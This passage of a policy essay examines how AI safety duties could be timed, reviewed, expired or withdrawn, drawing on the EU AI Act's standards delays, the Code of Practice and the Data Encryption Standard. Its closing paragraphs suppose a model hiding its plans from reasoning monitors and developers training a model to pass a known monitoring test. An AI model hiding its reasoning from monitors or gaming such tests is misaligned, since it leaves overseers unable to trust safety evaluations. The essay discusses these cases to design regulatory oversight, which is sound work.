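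The duty could also begin after the risk it addresses has appeared, because an AI system that can test another model's safeguards and investigate incidents may itself be capable enough to be dangerous. Such a system might share weaknesses with the model it checks. Such a duty suits routine reporting better than preventing catastrophes.

A requirement that takes effect once a measure is proven would be closer to what legislators need. For example, a filter could become compulsory a year after two independent evaluators found that it met a published standard. Developers would have notice, and the two sides would not have to agree on timing in advance. But somebody would have to pay for the evaluations, and companies that did not want the duty would have little reason to cooperate. A deadline would help. If the tests were incomplete by then, the regulator would have to decide on the available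 evidence and publish its reasons.

The EU nearly made the start of some AI Act duties depend on whether technical standards were ready. These duties, which apply to high-risk systems, rely on harmonised standards that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write by the end of April 2025. The bodies missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted special measures to finish the main standards by the last quarter of 2026, about a year and a half late. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available. The duties would begin by fixed dates even without that confirmation.

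Legislators instead chose the certainty of fixed dates. Under the amendments that took effect in July 2026, the duties begin in December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and in August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Companies can now plan, but if the standards are delayed again, either the duties will begin before they are ready or Parliament and the member states will have to change the law again. The delay also suggests that formal standards for frontier safeguards might take a long time, since these techniques change faster than most high-risk systems. The Act lets providers of the riskiest general-purpose models rely on the Code until a standard for those models exists.

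### Review, expiry and withdrawal

The Code requires signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's abilities and behaviour have not changed. They must update a report sooner if new testing methods cast serious doubt on the earlier assessment. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before it puts the change on the market. This last rule is particularly useful because it applies whenever such a change is made, rather than on a fixed date.

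The AI Act sets no similar timetable for reviewing the Code itself. Under Article 56, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate the Code's review and adaptation "as appropriate", particularly in light of emerging standards. The list of security controls could therefore stay the same while the companies' reports on them change twice a year. California does schedule a regular review, but of the definitions that decide which models and developers its law covers. From 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them.

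An expiry clause is stricter than a review because the duty ends unless somebody renews it. ICLE recommends both expiry clauses and compulsory reviews for AI rules. Expiry clauses suit unproven measures because supporters have to produce evidence to keep the mandate. But a useful rule can also expire because legislators are busy or divided. In July 2023, Congress let the federal programme that set security standards for high-risk chemical plants expire, although it had broad support. An AI law could reduce this problem by letting only the requirement to use a specific technique expire. The developer would still have a general duty to keep risk acceptable, and would have to explain what it was using instead.

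Regulators also need a way to withdraw a measure that has stopped working. Withdrawal can take years, as it did with the Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977 for federal agencies' sensitive but unclassified data. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke it in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. The government's standards agency restricted the original method to older systems in 1999, approved a stronger replacement in 2001 and withdrew the old standard in 2005, almost seven years after the group broke it.

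The agency had some good reasons to move in stages, because users needed something better to switch to and old equipment took time to replace. It also helped that the failure was clear, since anyone could see that the machine had found the key. By contrast, a frontier AI developer may replace its models several times in one year, and a safeguard can fail without leaving such clear evidence.

Under EU law, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard it considers faulty, and the Commission can then withdraw or restrict the standard's official recognition. After that, companies can no longer presume that they comply with the law by following the standard. American agencies must justify the repeal of a rule with evidence, as the Supreme Court held in the airbag case. This requirement protects good measures from political attack but also delays the removal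 of bad ones.

An AI regulator could act faster if it decided separately whether a developer must run a safeguard and whether the developer may rely on it. Suppose a law required reasoning monitors and a new model often hid its plans from them. The regulator could immediately stop developers from citing the monitors as a reason to release that model, which would force them to add another safeguard or restrict the model's use. It could decide later whether to drop the duty to run monitors. In the meantime, the monitors might still catch some failures and work well on older models still in use.

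The law would need a test for the first decision. Developers could run the same monitoring test on every new model before release and send the result to the regulator. An outside evaluator could repeat part of the test. If the score fell below a published minimum, the monitor would automatically stop counting as protection for that model. A developer might train its model to do well on a test it knew in advance, so the evaluator should keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly.
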